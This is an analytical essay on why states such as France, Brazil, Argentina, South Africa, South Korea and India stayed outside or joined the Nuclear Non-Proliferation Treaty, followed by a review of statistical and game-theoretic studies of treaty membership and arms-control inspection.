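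France objected more to limits on what it could sell than to inspectors. In the mid-1970s it agreed to supply reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, and a research reactor to Iraq, one of its main oil suppliers. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, so a country with such a plant can make material for bombs.

The NPT would not have forbidden these sales. It requires only that members export under safeguards, and France, Pakistan and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement for the Pakistani plant in March 1976. South Korea and Iraq were already members. West Germany agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil within two months of ratifying the treaty. Exports therefore explain why France resisted the stricter rules that Washington wanted after India's 1974 test, but not why it stayed out of the treaty.

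*U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) traces this dispute through American, French and Indian archives. Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world grew from 5.5 to 18 per cent, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 per cent. Both industries needed foreign orders because the French home market was saturated and protesters were occupying reactor sites in West Germany. In July 1974 the American Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium. European customers began to doubt that the United States was a reliable supplier, which gave France and West Germany another reason to develop and sell their own fuel technology. Both countries suspected that American calls for export controls were partly an attempt to hold back competitors.

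France could not join the existing committee of exporters, which was limited to parties and prospective parties to the NPT. The United States therefore brought the main suppliers together in London in 1975, forming the group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part on condition that decisions were unanimous and did not affect existing contracts, and that any member could leave. It rejected an American proposal to allow reprocessing only in multinational plants.

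These terms protected the Pakistan contract. When Henry Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, objected in March 1976, the French foreign minister replied that the sale followed the principles agreed in London, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). Jacques Chirac, then prime minister, publicly refused to discuss the contract with Washington, citing national sovereignty. The atomic energy commission (CEA), which supplied most of the government's technical advice, also supported the sale. One of its experts told the Foreign Ministry that anyone could do reprocessing.

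President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted better relations with the United States and more control over the CEA. He did not want to cancel contracts himself, because the government might have to compensate French companies and would seem to be giving in to the Americans. So he let Washington put pressure on the customers. South Korea gave up its plant in January 1976, but Pakistan refused.

Chirac resigned that August, and Giscard set up a council to supervise nuclear exports. In December France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants. According to Papers Past's *French nuclear decision*, it promised fuel to buyers of French reactors so that they would not need their own plants, but apparently left the Pakistan contract in place. By early 1977 France was willing to cancel that contract too, according to NonProArchive's *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), though Pakistan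 was unlikely to agree before its March election.

France finally ended its cooperation on the plant in 1978. A French official told the Americans that the decision was "absolutely firm", according to a cable in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. But US Embassy Vienna's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978) records that France would not announce it for fear of controversy at home. Pakistan was soon looking for another supplier, according to US Embassy Paris' *Elysée Views on Reprocessing Issues* (1978).

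France is the clearest case of industrial interests keeping a country outside an arms control regime, because it already had the bomb and so had no weapons option to hide. But commerce was not its only motive. Sarkar writes that the Gaullists also thought more nuclear-armed states would weaken the superpowers' dominance, though Francis Perrin had seen each new nuclear state as a loss for France.

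Washington had less success with West Germany than with France. The French government controlled its nuclear industry, so Washington could trade favours with it, and let France buy an advanced computer for its weapons programme partly in the hope of help on exports. In West Germany, Washington had to deal with more companies and had less to offer that the government wanted, and the ministries of research and economics both favoured exports. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil and did not accept until 1990 that customers must put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. Stewart (2025) argues in *Finally a functional regime* that the suppliers' group was incomplete until the 1990s and traces the delay to France.

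### Brazil's screened centrifuges

Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 but has continued to limit what inspectors may see. In 2004 it was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges developed by its navy. Centrifuges spin uranium at high speed to concentrate the kind needed for reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, for bombs. Brazil put screens around the centrifuges and told the IAEA that it was protecting trade secrets. Inspectors could still measure the uranium going in and coming out, which was the approach West Germany and Japan had fought for in 1970.

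That principle works less well for an enrichment plant. An operator could feed in undeclared uranium, or rearrange the pipes to enrich uranium beyond the declared level. In late 2004 the two sides agreed that inspectors could check the pipes and connections around the centrifuges without seeing the machines themselves.

Brazil may have had real secrets to protect, since its engineers said their design was unusually efficient. Some American critics suspected that it was hiding parts copied from a foreign design. But Brazil was not a significant exporter of enrichment technology, so it had fewer sales to lose than the major exporters. In 1983 the main owners of centrifuge technology, including West Germany and Japan, agreed to let inspectors into their centrifuge halls at short notice, which suggests that commercial secrecy alone did not require Brazil's screens.

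Brazil has also refused the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that the IAEA approved in 1997 after discovering Iraq's secret weapons programme. The protocol requires states to declare more of their nuclear work and gives inspectors access to more places, so they can look for undeclared activities. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil gave a reason unrelated to industry. It said it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming.

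Brazil's navy has its own reason for caution. Since the late 1970s it has been developing a submarine reactor that would run on enriched uranium. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not nuclear-powered ships, and INFCIRC/153 lets a state remove material from safeguards while the material is in a permitted military use. The state must tell the IAEA how much material is involved, but need not reveal military secrets. Brazil's safeguards agreement has a similar clause, and in 2022 Brazil began talks with the agency about how to apply it.

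Australia is seeking a comparable arrangement for the submarines it plans to acquire with American and British help, and it has accepted the Additional Protocol. A country can therefore accept the protocol and still have naval reactors, though Australia will receive its reactors sealed and will not enrich uranium for them. Brazil makes its own fuel and has more that it might want to hide. None of this is evidence that Brazil wants a bomb, which its constitution forbids. Its refusal seems to come more from the navy's secrecy and from resentment of the nuclear powers than from any commercial loss.

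In 2026 Brazil still has neither a nuclear submarine in service nor an Additional Protocol. It has lost little by refusing the protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it accepted Brazil's joint inspection agency with Argentina as a substitute. Germany, which once delayed ratifying the NPT to limit IAEA safeguards, called for stronger safeguards at the treaty's 2026 review conference.

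## What brought holdouts in: bargains, pressure and political change

South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, Argentina in 1995, and Brazil in 1998 after thirty years outside it. None of the three got better terms than the treaty had offered in 1968. India still has not joined, but since 2008 it has had access to much of the civil nuclear trade that the treaty promises to members. Several things usually changed at once before a holdout changed its position, so the order of events matters a good deal in working out the cause.

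### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the late 1970s Argentina and Brazil were both under military rule, and both were trying to enrich uranium and separate plutonium. Many outsiders feared a nuclear arms race. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, used declassified papers and a three-day group interview with former officials from both countries, and found that the two governments feared each other much less than outsiders had assumed. Argentine officials knew about Brazil's secret "parallel" programme. Brazilian leaders were not worried enough by Argentina's progress to respond to it.

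The governments of Argentina and Brazil both resented American non-proliferation policy, especially under President Carter. They settled a long dispute over the Paraná river in 1979, and the next year a Brazilian president visited Argentina for the first time in more than four decades. They then began to cooperate on nuclear technology. Soldiers and diplomats on both sides hoped that a common front would protect their programmes from pressure to join the NPT, but the cooperation eventually led both countries into the treaty.

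Over the 1980s Argentina and Brazil got used to telling each other about their nuclear work. Argentina told Brazil in 1983, before announcing it publicly, that it had learned to enrich uranium, and Brazil gave Argentina the same advance notice in 1987. That July President José Sarney of Brazil toured the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and the following April he showed President Raúl Alfonsín a secret Brazilian one. Both presidents were civilians who had recently taken over from generals, and the visits helped them assert control over their armed forces. Argentina also chose to overlook a shaft site for nuclear tests at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, which Brazil denied until 1990.

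In November 1990 Presidents Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil jointly renounced nuclear weapons. In 1991 their governments set up a joint inspection agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. They also gave up the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, and in December they agreed to IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Together these commitments covered nearly everything the NPT would require of them, although Brazil's parliament took years to approve them. Their main remaining objection was that the treaty divided its members into two classes. Argentina dropped that objection in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

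### Solingen on coalitions, Hymans on leaders

*The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, by the political scientist Etel Solingen (1994), gives the best-known explanation of why the two countries changed course around 1990. It contrasts governments that want to open the economy to foreign trade and investment with governments that want to protect it. Exporters, large banks and finance ministries tend to support opening. State companies, firms that compete with imports and their workers tend to oppose it, often alongside nationalist or religious movements and parts of the army.

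Leaders who want an open economy need foreign loans, investment and technology, which from the 1970s were harder to get for a state that refused inspections. These leaders also have a domestic reason to cut back a secret nuclear programme, since it is a large state enterprise with powerful backers and a budget that nobody supervises. Solingen argues that they see little value in keeping the option of a bomb, so they are not simply trading it for economic benefits. Leaders who reject the world economy lose less by refusing inspections, and their defiance wins them nationalist votes.

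Menem and Collor fit this well. Both won office promising to control inflation and quickly opened their economies. Menem handed Argentina's nuclear programme, which the navy had protected for more than 35 years, to a planning director who wanted to privatise it. Collor shut the presumed test sites. Spektor's evidence also supports part of the argument, since finance ministries and some companies in both countries had come to see the nuclear programmes as an obstacle to foreign investment.

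The theory is less able to explain the decade before, when generals began the cooperation. Solingen describes their economic policies as a mixture of protection and openness. This may be accurate, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a mixed coalition can explain almost any mixed policy. The theory also doesn't fully explain Brazil, which renounced the bomb in 1990 but refused to join the NPT for another eight years. Solingen suggested in 1994 that the refusal was a concession to nationalists, including some in the military. This is plausible, and it would mean that the treaty's symbolism was harder to accept than its inspections.

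Solingen also thought the Israeli Labor party's return to power in 1992 foreshadowed a greater willingness to accept regional nuclear limits and eventually a nuclear-free zone. That has not happened. India began to open its economy in 1991 and has since opened it much further, but it tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and has never moved towards the NPT. Solingen claimed only that open economies make restraint more likely, and she blamed India's hesitation on the weakness of its reformers. Still, her explanation seems to work best for states that had little military use for a bomb.

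Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* that the consequences of building a bomb are so uncertain that leaders can't decide by weighing pros and cons, so they fall back on how they see their nation. He calls the leaders who want a bomb oppositional nationalists. They see their country as naturally opposed to a foreign enemy and at least its equal, so they feel both fear and pride. In his view, few capable states have nuclear weapons because most leaders don't think this way. *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans 2006) puts the share of capable states that have built them at about one in five.

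Hymans measures these attitudes partly by analysing how leaders talk about other countries in their major speeches. His analysis covered thirty years of Australian prime ministers and classed two of them, John Gorton and William McMahon, as likely oppositional nationalists. Gorton tried to get a bomb, but McMahon tried to stop him. Hymans reports this misfit himself and treats the speeches as only one indicator, but the misfit is serious because he studied so few cases.

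His account of Argentina is more persuasive. In *Argentina's nuclear ambition*, Hymans (2009) finds hardly any important Argentines who wanted a bomb. Successive presidents, military and civilian, were "sportsmanlike" nationalists, proud of their country but not afraid of its rivals. Their pride led them to reject the NPT and develop their own nuclear technology, but they considered a bomb a "strategic absurdity". Until the 1990s, foreign pressure mostly made them more determined to acquire the technology that foreigners wanted to deny them.

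Solingen and Hymans disagree about what changed in Argentina. Solingen describes leaders who restrained a nuclear programme once they needed foreign money, while Hymans thinks those leaders had no ambition to build weapons. Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008) reviewed both scholars' books in *Divining Nuclear Intentions* and found that the two also differ over how rational leaders are and how readily to accept explanations with several causes. The reviewers admired both books but thought both tended to read too much into the evidence.

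Spektor's papers support Hymans on the question of the bomb. Even in Brazil, the officers who wanted a weapon some day never gained much influence, and the navy, which came to dominate the programme, argued against one. But Argentine presidents had held the attitude Hymans describes for decades, so it cannot explain why policy changed around 1990. Solingen points to an economic crisis and a new coalition, which can explain the timing. Argentina could join fairly easily once its politics changed because its government did not have to give up anything it thought it needed for defence.

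### South Africa: the threat recedes

South Africa had much more to give up. By the end of the 1980s it had secretly built six nuclear bombs. President F.W. de Klerk took office in 1989 and soon ordered the programme closed. South Africa dismantled the bombs and joined the NPT in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, but it did not admit until March 1993 that the bombs had existed.

De Klerk then told parliament that South Africa had wanted a deterrent because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa and the Cuban troops who had been in Angola since 1975. In December 1988 Cuba, Angola and South Africa agreed that the Cubans would leave and that Namibia, which South Africa controlled, would become independent. The Cold War ended soon afterwards, and by de Klerk's account the bombs no longer had a purpose.

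The dates are consistent with this, but they also fit other explanations. P.W. Botha was still president when the three countries signed the agreement, and he stayed in office for another eight months without giving up the bombs. De Klerk was also preparing to end white minority rule. He wanted foreign governments to lift sanctions, and he may not have wanted to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. Citing the vanished Soviet threat in a speech was more dignified than giving either of those reasons. Solingen counts South Africa as a case of economic opening, and notes that no superpower had offered to protect it in return.

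The end of the war in Angola probably made disarmament acceptable to South Africa's armed forces, but the change of leadership better explains why the government went through with it. South Africa gave up little by joining the NPT, because it had already destroyed its bombs.

### South Korea: a supplier's ultimatum

South Korea took almost seven years to ratify the NPT after signing it. Its diplomats said the delay was because China and North Korea were still outside the treaty. But President Park Chung Hee had also lost confidence in American protection, so he had started a secret weapons programme.

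According to *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime* (Jang, 2017), South Korea's government decided in 1972 to make the bomb from plutonium. It wanted Canadian heavy-water reactors, which would produce large amounts of spent fuel suitable for reprocessing and make the country less dependent on enriched uranium from the United States. In May 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Shocked, the Canadian government decided to sell nuclear technology only to countries that had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

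Jang, a former South Korean diplomat, uses Korean and Canadian archives to reconstruct how South Korea came to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 1974 South Korea's foreign minister said in Ottawa that his government might ratify if Canada's reactor sale depended on it. On 20 January 1975 Canada announced that it would reconsider the sale if South Korea refused. Korean ministers recommended acceptance three days later, President Park approved on 7 March, and the National Assembly ratified the treaty on 19 March.

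Many scholars, including Solingen and Nicholas Miller, had credited American pressure for South Korea's ratification. Jang's dates make that unlikely. In January the State Department confirmed that it was not making any dealings with South Korea conditional on ratification. American agencies did not conclude that South Korea had a weapons programme until late February, and the Korean government, up to the prime minister, had already agreed to ratify while the White House was still deciding what to do. Senators proposed withholding a reactor loan on 7 March, the day Park approved ratification.

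O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, finds that Canada also used its uranium to push Italy towards ratification. The United States had more leverage overall, but threats were harder for it to make because it had so many other interests in its alliances. It had not always wanted its allies to join, either. Nixon and Kissinger had secretly told Japan that they did not want it to ratify, because they hoped to keep China unsure about Japanese intentions. Kissinger reversed this advice only after India's test. The earlier advice probably explains some of the Japanese delay that can look like domestic indecision.

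South Korea's ratification did not end its weapons programme. Park's government had joined the treaty to buy reactors it wanted for making plutonium, and it went on negotiating for the French reprocessing plant. It gave up the plant in January 1976 under pressure from Canada and the United States, and the reactor sale went ahead the day after it assured Canada of this, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Park suspended the weapons programme under heavy American pressure in December 1976, 21 months after Canada got the ratification, according to a CIA report discussed in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

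### When the threat of sanctions works

Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law and the United States began to use them regularly.

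The success of threatened sanctions is hard to see because a state that takes the threat seriously never starts a weapons programme, so it is never sanctioned. Most states that are sanctioned expected it and went ahead anyway, so studying only imposed sanctions makes sanctions look less useful than they are. Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

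Miller expects the threat to work on states that depend on the United States. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), he points out that earlier nuclear weapons programmes included American friends such as South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Israel and France, while the recent ones belonged to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which had little to lose in their relations with the United States. All four had joined the NPT, so Miller's argument applies more to who tries to build a bomb than to who joins a treaty.

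South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty too early to be an example of what Miller describes, though the end of its weapons programme the following year comes closer. Hymans objects more broadly to theories like Miller's, on the grounds that few capable states had built weapons even before outside pressure became serious in the mid-1970s. But they could both be right, because Hymans counts states that finished a bomb and Miller counts states that started work on one. Another reviewer, Coe, complained in an ISSF roundtable that Miller neglects the Soviet Union.

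In her *Author's Response* to reviewers of her later book, Solingen accepts that American coercion mattered in South Korea, but argues that it worked because Park's hold on power depended on economic growth, exports and foreign capital. American commitments did not persuade Pakistan to give up its programme. She considers Israel a weaker example because Nixon decided not to use his leverage there.

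Pressure also has to stop when the target complies. Miller (2019) recommends quick and meaningful relief from sanctions after a bargain, since otherwise a government has little reason to make one. He doubts that disarmament by the nuclear powers would achieve as much. In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, Miller (2024) concludes that American policy on disarmament was not a major factor in whether key countries made non-proliferation commitments. Argentina and Brazil did join without the disarmament they had demanded, but Washington and Moscow had begun deep cuts to their arsenals by then, so the two cases do not settle whether disarmament matters.

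### India: an exception instead of membership

India's nuclear tests in May 1998 triggered automatic American sanctions. The United States cut off most aid, military sales and export credits, and opposed international loans. Japan froze new aid, and the Security Council called on India to join the NPT and the test ban, but India joined neither. Miller's argument would predict this refusal, because India had worked on nuclear technology for decades and had never relied on American protection. The United States began easing the sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted help from India and Pakistan after the 11 September attacks.

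In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a different approach. India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civil ones to IAEA inspectors. It would sign an Additional Protocol, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, follow the international suppliers' export rules, and refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. In return, the United States would change its law and ask other suppliers to change their rules so that India could buy reactors and fuel.

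India decided which facilities counted as civil, and it opened 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, to inspection and kept the others closed. It accepted no limit on making material for weapons and no legal ban on testing. The 2005 statement called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", which gave it some of the recognition it had long wanted without calling it a nuclear-weapon state.

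In July 2008 the communist parties that had kept Singh's coalition in power withdrew their support over the agreement, arguing that it would tie India too closely to the United States. Singh survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. Objections to foreign influence thus nearly defeated an agreement that let India keep its weapons and stay outside the NPT.

The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement in August 2008, and on 6 September the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that importing countries must put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to agree, after India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. Congress approved India's nuclear agreement with the United States a few weeks later.

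India then joined three other export control groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in December 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in January 2018. It also applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but that group decides by consensus, and China has insisted on common criteria for all states outside the NPT, including Pakistan. India was still collecting endorsements in 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to the bid, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

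Critics said all this rewarded India for refusing the treaty. According to Stimson Center (2018), people in Washington often argued in 2008 about whether India had been treated too leniently, and the argument came up again over the suppliers' group. Other states had given up the bomb to get the trade that India now got while keeping it. Importing fuel for its power stations could also free more of India's own uranium for weapons. Spektor reports a similar complaint from Brazil, which saw the United States rewarding a state outside the NPT while punishing Iran, a member.

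The charge describes the bargain fairly, though India had first gone without most nuclear trade for over thirty years. There is less evidence that the exception tempted others. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and Washington refused, and no member has left the NPT in the hope of getting India's terms. Few could expect them, since the United States wanted a large partner in Asia as China grew stronger, and most holdouts could not fill that role. This aim probably did more to produce the offer than anything India had conceded.

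India has also been slow to use what it won. It soon began importing more uranium, but a 2010 accident liability law discouraged foreign reactor builders, and no American company has yet completed a reactor under the agreement. India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support* reports that the SHANTI Act of December 2025 repealed that law and opened the nuclear industry to private companies. In August 2026 the government was still preparing to open the sector to private and foreign investors, according to The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026).

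### Routes compared

The times in the last column run from the event that best marks the change of course, which is a matter of judgement.

| State | Route | Conditions that seem to have mattered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | New governing coalition | Economic crisis, little fear of Brazil, and joint inspections first | Just over 4 years from renouncing the bomb to joining |
| Brazil | New governing coalition | The same, with stronger nationalist and military resistance | Nearly 8 years from renouncing the bomb to joining |
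| South Africa | Removal of the threat | Peace in Angola and the approaching end of white rule | About 2½ years from the Angola agreement to joining |
| South Korea | Pressure from a supplier | A reactor it badly wanted, which Canada could refuse to sell | 3 months from ultimatum to membership; 20 more to suspend the weapons programme |
| India | Negotiated exception | American interest in a partner against China | Just over 3 years from the announcement to the suppliers' waiver; still outside the NPT |
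| France | End of the order it objected to | The Cold War's end, and isolation within Europe | 14 months from announcement to accession |
| Israel | Private understanding instead of membership | Secrecy, and a patron unwilling to press | Still outside after 58 years |

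## Statistical and formal tests of who joins and when

Case studies can show why one state held out, but not whether the same cause delayed others. Christopher Way of Cornell University addressed this question at a Montreal workshop listed in McGill University's *Leaders and laggards* (2004). His working paper with Karthika Sasikumar on when and why countries sign the NPT pointed to both security and economic concerns. Verdier (2008) later estimated how much several of these concerns mattered in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*.

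### From a yearly chance to an expected delay

Verdier used a hazard model, a method best known from medical research on how long patients survive. It estimates the chance that a state joins the treaty in a given year if it has not already joined. A state leaves the data when it ratifies. India and Israel never ratify, so they stay in the data, and each year they spend outside the treaty counts as evidence. The researcher does not have to guess when they might join.

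Verdier's largest sample covers 157 countries up to 2002, 151 of which ratified the treaty. The 157 countries spent a combined 1,246 years outside it, so on average a state outside had about a 12 per cent chance of joining in any year (151 ÷ 1,246). If that chance never changed, the expected wait would be about 8.3 years (1 ÷ 0.12).

A hazard model estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the chance that a state joins. In Verdier's results, a long-running rivalry with another state multiplies that chance by 0.59, a cut of 41 per cent, and a formal defence guarantee from a superpower raises it by 71 per cent. The table applies these estimates to four invented states.

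| Invented state | Yearly chance of joining | Expected wait | Chance of still being outside after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, no guarantee | 12% | 8.3 years | 28% |
| Rival only | 7.1% | 14 years | 48% |
| Guarantee only | 20.5% | 4.9 years | 10% |
| Rival and guarantee | 12.1% | 8.3 years | 28% |

On these estimates, a superpower's protection almost exactly cancels the delay caused by a rival. The waiting times are only illustrations, because the real chance of joining varied considerably from year to year. Verdier's type of model allows for this variation and estimates only the multipliers.

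### Verdier's three groups of states

Verdier derived his predictions from a formal model in which the superpowers try to induce all other states to show restraint. A single treaty is easy to negotiate, but it offers every member the same reward, so a treaty generous enough for the most reluctant state would give all the others more than they need to join. Separate deals avoid this excess but take more work. The superpowers therefore do best with a modest treaty for states that give up little, extra guarantees or threats for states that give up more, and no deal for the few that would require too much.

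The model also implies that if the superpowers punish refusal to join more harshly, they must punish cheating more harshly too, because the threat brings in members who never wanted to join. Verdier has in mind members like South Korea, which ratified to get a Canadian reactor and kept its weapons programme going.

Richer and more populous countries took longer to join, as Verdier expected. A country one standard deviation above the average in income per head was 35 per cent less likely to join in any given year, and one equally far above the average in population was 23 per cent less likely. The number of states already in the treaty made no noticeable difference, which counts against simple peer pressure as an explanation. Democracies joined no faster than other states.

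The results for rivals and guarantees depend on how the model treats Latin America. Neither had a statistically clear effect in Verdier's first version, but both did once he added a separate variable for the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin American states. Rio Pact members were 57 per cent less likely to join the NPT in a given year, and Verdier says he has no ready explanation for this. One possibility is that Latin American governments could make much the same promise without the NPT, through their own regional treaty banning nuclear weapons.

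Verdier also found that states joined at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. He attributes this to the suppliers of nuclear technology, who had stopped coordinating their export controls and so made it easier to stay outside. But a variable that marks a period also captures the effects of everything else that happened in those years. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all joined after 1990, and changes of government explain their timing better than export controls do.

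### What the joining data leave out

Only six of the 157 countries had not ratified by the end of the data. The estimates therefore provide little evidence about permanent holdouts and mostly compare early joiners with late ones, many of which could never have built a bomb. Verdier mentions Saint Lucia, which would have joined without being offered anything in return. If a small state took ten years to ratify because its foreign ministry neglected the matter, the model treats that delay the same as ten years of resistance by Brazil.

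Verdier left out the five recognised nuclear powers, so his data exclude France, the clearest case of refusal on grounds of autonomy. He also counts only ratification, so his data do not distinguish West Germany in 1972, which had signed the treaty and was negotiating inspection terms, from India, which had rejected it.

Prestige is even harder to study this way because no variable in the model measures it. Verdier interprets the delay among rich and populous countries as a sign that they could more easily afford a bomb. But these are also the countries most likely to expect a high rank under Mukherjee's theory, and the ones with nuclear industries to protect, so the same estimate fits all three explanations.

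The superpowers did not give out guarantees at random either. They may have protected states that were already inclined to follow them, in which case the loyalty attributed to the guarantee came before it. Successful threats are also hard to see in the data, as Miller argues about sanctions.

### Whether members behave differently

A state considering a treaty will want to know whether the treaty restrains its other members. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to measure this for the NPT in 2016. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why simply comparing members with non-members is misleading. Some governments joined because they had never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one and gave it up under pressure, and in others a new leader came to regret that a predecessor had signed. These governments look the same in the data, and they all have reason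 to claim that they never wanted a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tested whether countries that had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to be pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified, given its circumstances, and then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. They estimated the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. Only six of the thirteen earlier studies they reviewed had found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation.

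CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that the treaty may restrain its members partly because membership gives states better information about one another, which makes cheating riskier, and partly because of domestic politics.

The pairing works only if the measured circumstances capture how much a government wanted the bomb, which a government would hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. This makes the result more believable, but CSIS still doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, because nobody can assign treaty membership at random. Historians also disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, and there are so few programmes that recoding one or two can change a result.

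Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) argues that states were readier to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the regime looked effective, judging by its membership, inspections, enforcement and history of cooperation. Few states want to give up the bomb unless others do the same, and they cannot be sure that others will, so they look at how the treaty has worked so far. Kaplow supports this argument with statistical tests and archival studies of Australia and Switzerland. If he is right, stricter inspections can attract members, though many scholars expect them to deter states from joining.

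Kaplow and Verdier seem to disagree about whether a larger membership attracts more members, but both may be right. The most willing states join first, so as membership grows, the states still outside are increasingly reluctant ones. That would hide a real effect of the treaty's size. Kaplow's measure also includes inspections and enforcement, not just the number of members.

The same reasoning applies to states that have already joined. Kaplow, in *Research*, reports a study of weapons programmes between 1968 and 2010, which found that treaty members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons after a run of recent violations by others. The violations may have made governments lose confidence in the treaty, or a wider danger, such as a regional arms race, may have led several members to cheat at around the same time.

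In a 2024 paper, Kaplow tested whether the causes of proliferation have stayed the same since 1945. He built statistical models from one period, checked how well they predicted weapons programmes in others, and found that the causes had shifted. Seeking a bomb is a different decision from joining a treaty, but the finding is still a good reason not to assume that Verdier's 41 and 71 per cent would hold for another treaty in another period.

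### Why the superpowers worked together

Verdier's model treats the superpowers as one buyer and does not explain why two enemies cooperated. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) uses a game-theoretic model to explain this. Some scholars describe the NPT as a grand bargain that most states were glad to accept, and others as a cartel that the strong imposed on the weak. Coe and Vaynman think the bargain and the cartel depended on each other. Most states would give up the bomb if they expected others to do so, but a few would want one regardless, and if those few built one, the rest might follow. The superpowers could coerce a few states but not dozens, so coercion worked only because most states complied willingly.

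Neither superpower wanted to restrain its allies alone. If the United States had done so while the Soviet Union armed its own allies, the United States would have borne the burden and ended up weaker. Coe and Vaynman argue that both governments became willing to cooperate after seeing nuclear weapons make France more independent of the United States and China more independent of the Soviet Union. They tested the argument on a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and found support for their predictions.

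The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this account of the motive in *Article Review Forum 68* (introduced by Maddux, 2017). He argues that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that Washington changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States, which made sharing nuclear weapons with allies too dangerous. His argument would change the explanation of why the superpowers cooperated, but not of how their cooperation worked.

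Nixon tolerated Israel's refusal and privately advised Japan not to ratify, which is a bigger problem for the model. The superpowers may have colluded in general, but a holdout that mattered to one of them could expect an exception.

Another reviewer in the same forum, Julia Macdonald, asks what happens when there are no longer two superpowers able and willing to share the work. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that competition between the great powers is now eroding the cooperation that sustained the regime. If Coe and Vaynman are right, this matters even for states that don't want a bomb, because their restraint depended on someone else dealing with the few that did.

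### When inspection itself is dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so rarely agree to limit arms, when an arms race costs both sides money and often leaves them about where they started. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation, but it is incomplete because a state can let inspectors in to prove that it is not cheating.

Their answer is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to check a base for banned weapons may also show how to attack it. A deal must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information than keep the deal.

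The first requirement says that a state will comply if what it risks losing is at least as great as what it could gain by cheating. Leaving out the discount for time, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × D ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect it. D is the value of the deal, which the cheater loses once the other side finds out, from inspectors or because the weapon appears. G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

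In an invented example where λ is 0.2, D is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, the right side is 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so inspectors need at least a 62.5 per cent chance of catching a cheat. If any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance would also reveal the state's air defences, no level of inspection satisfies both parties, even though both would gain from a deal. A deal would become possible if a better method let inspectors reach a 70 per cent chance without revealing the defences.

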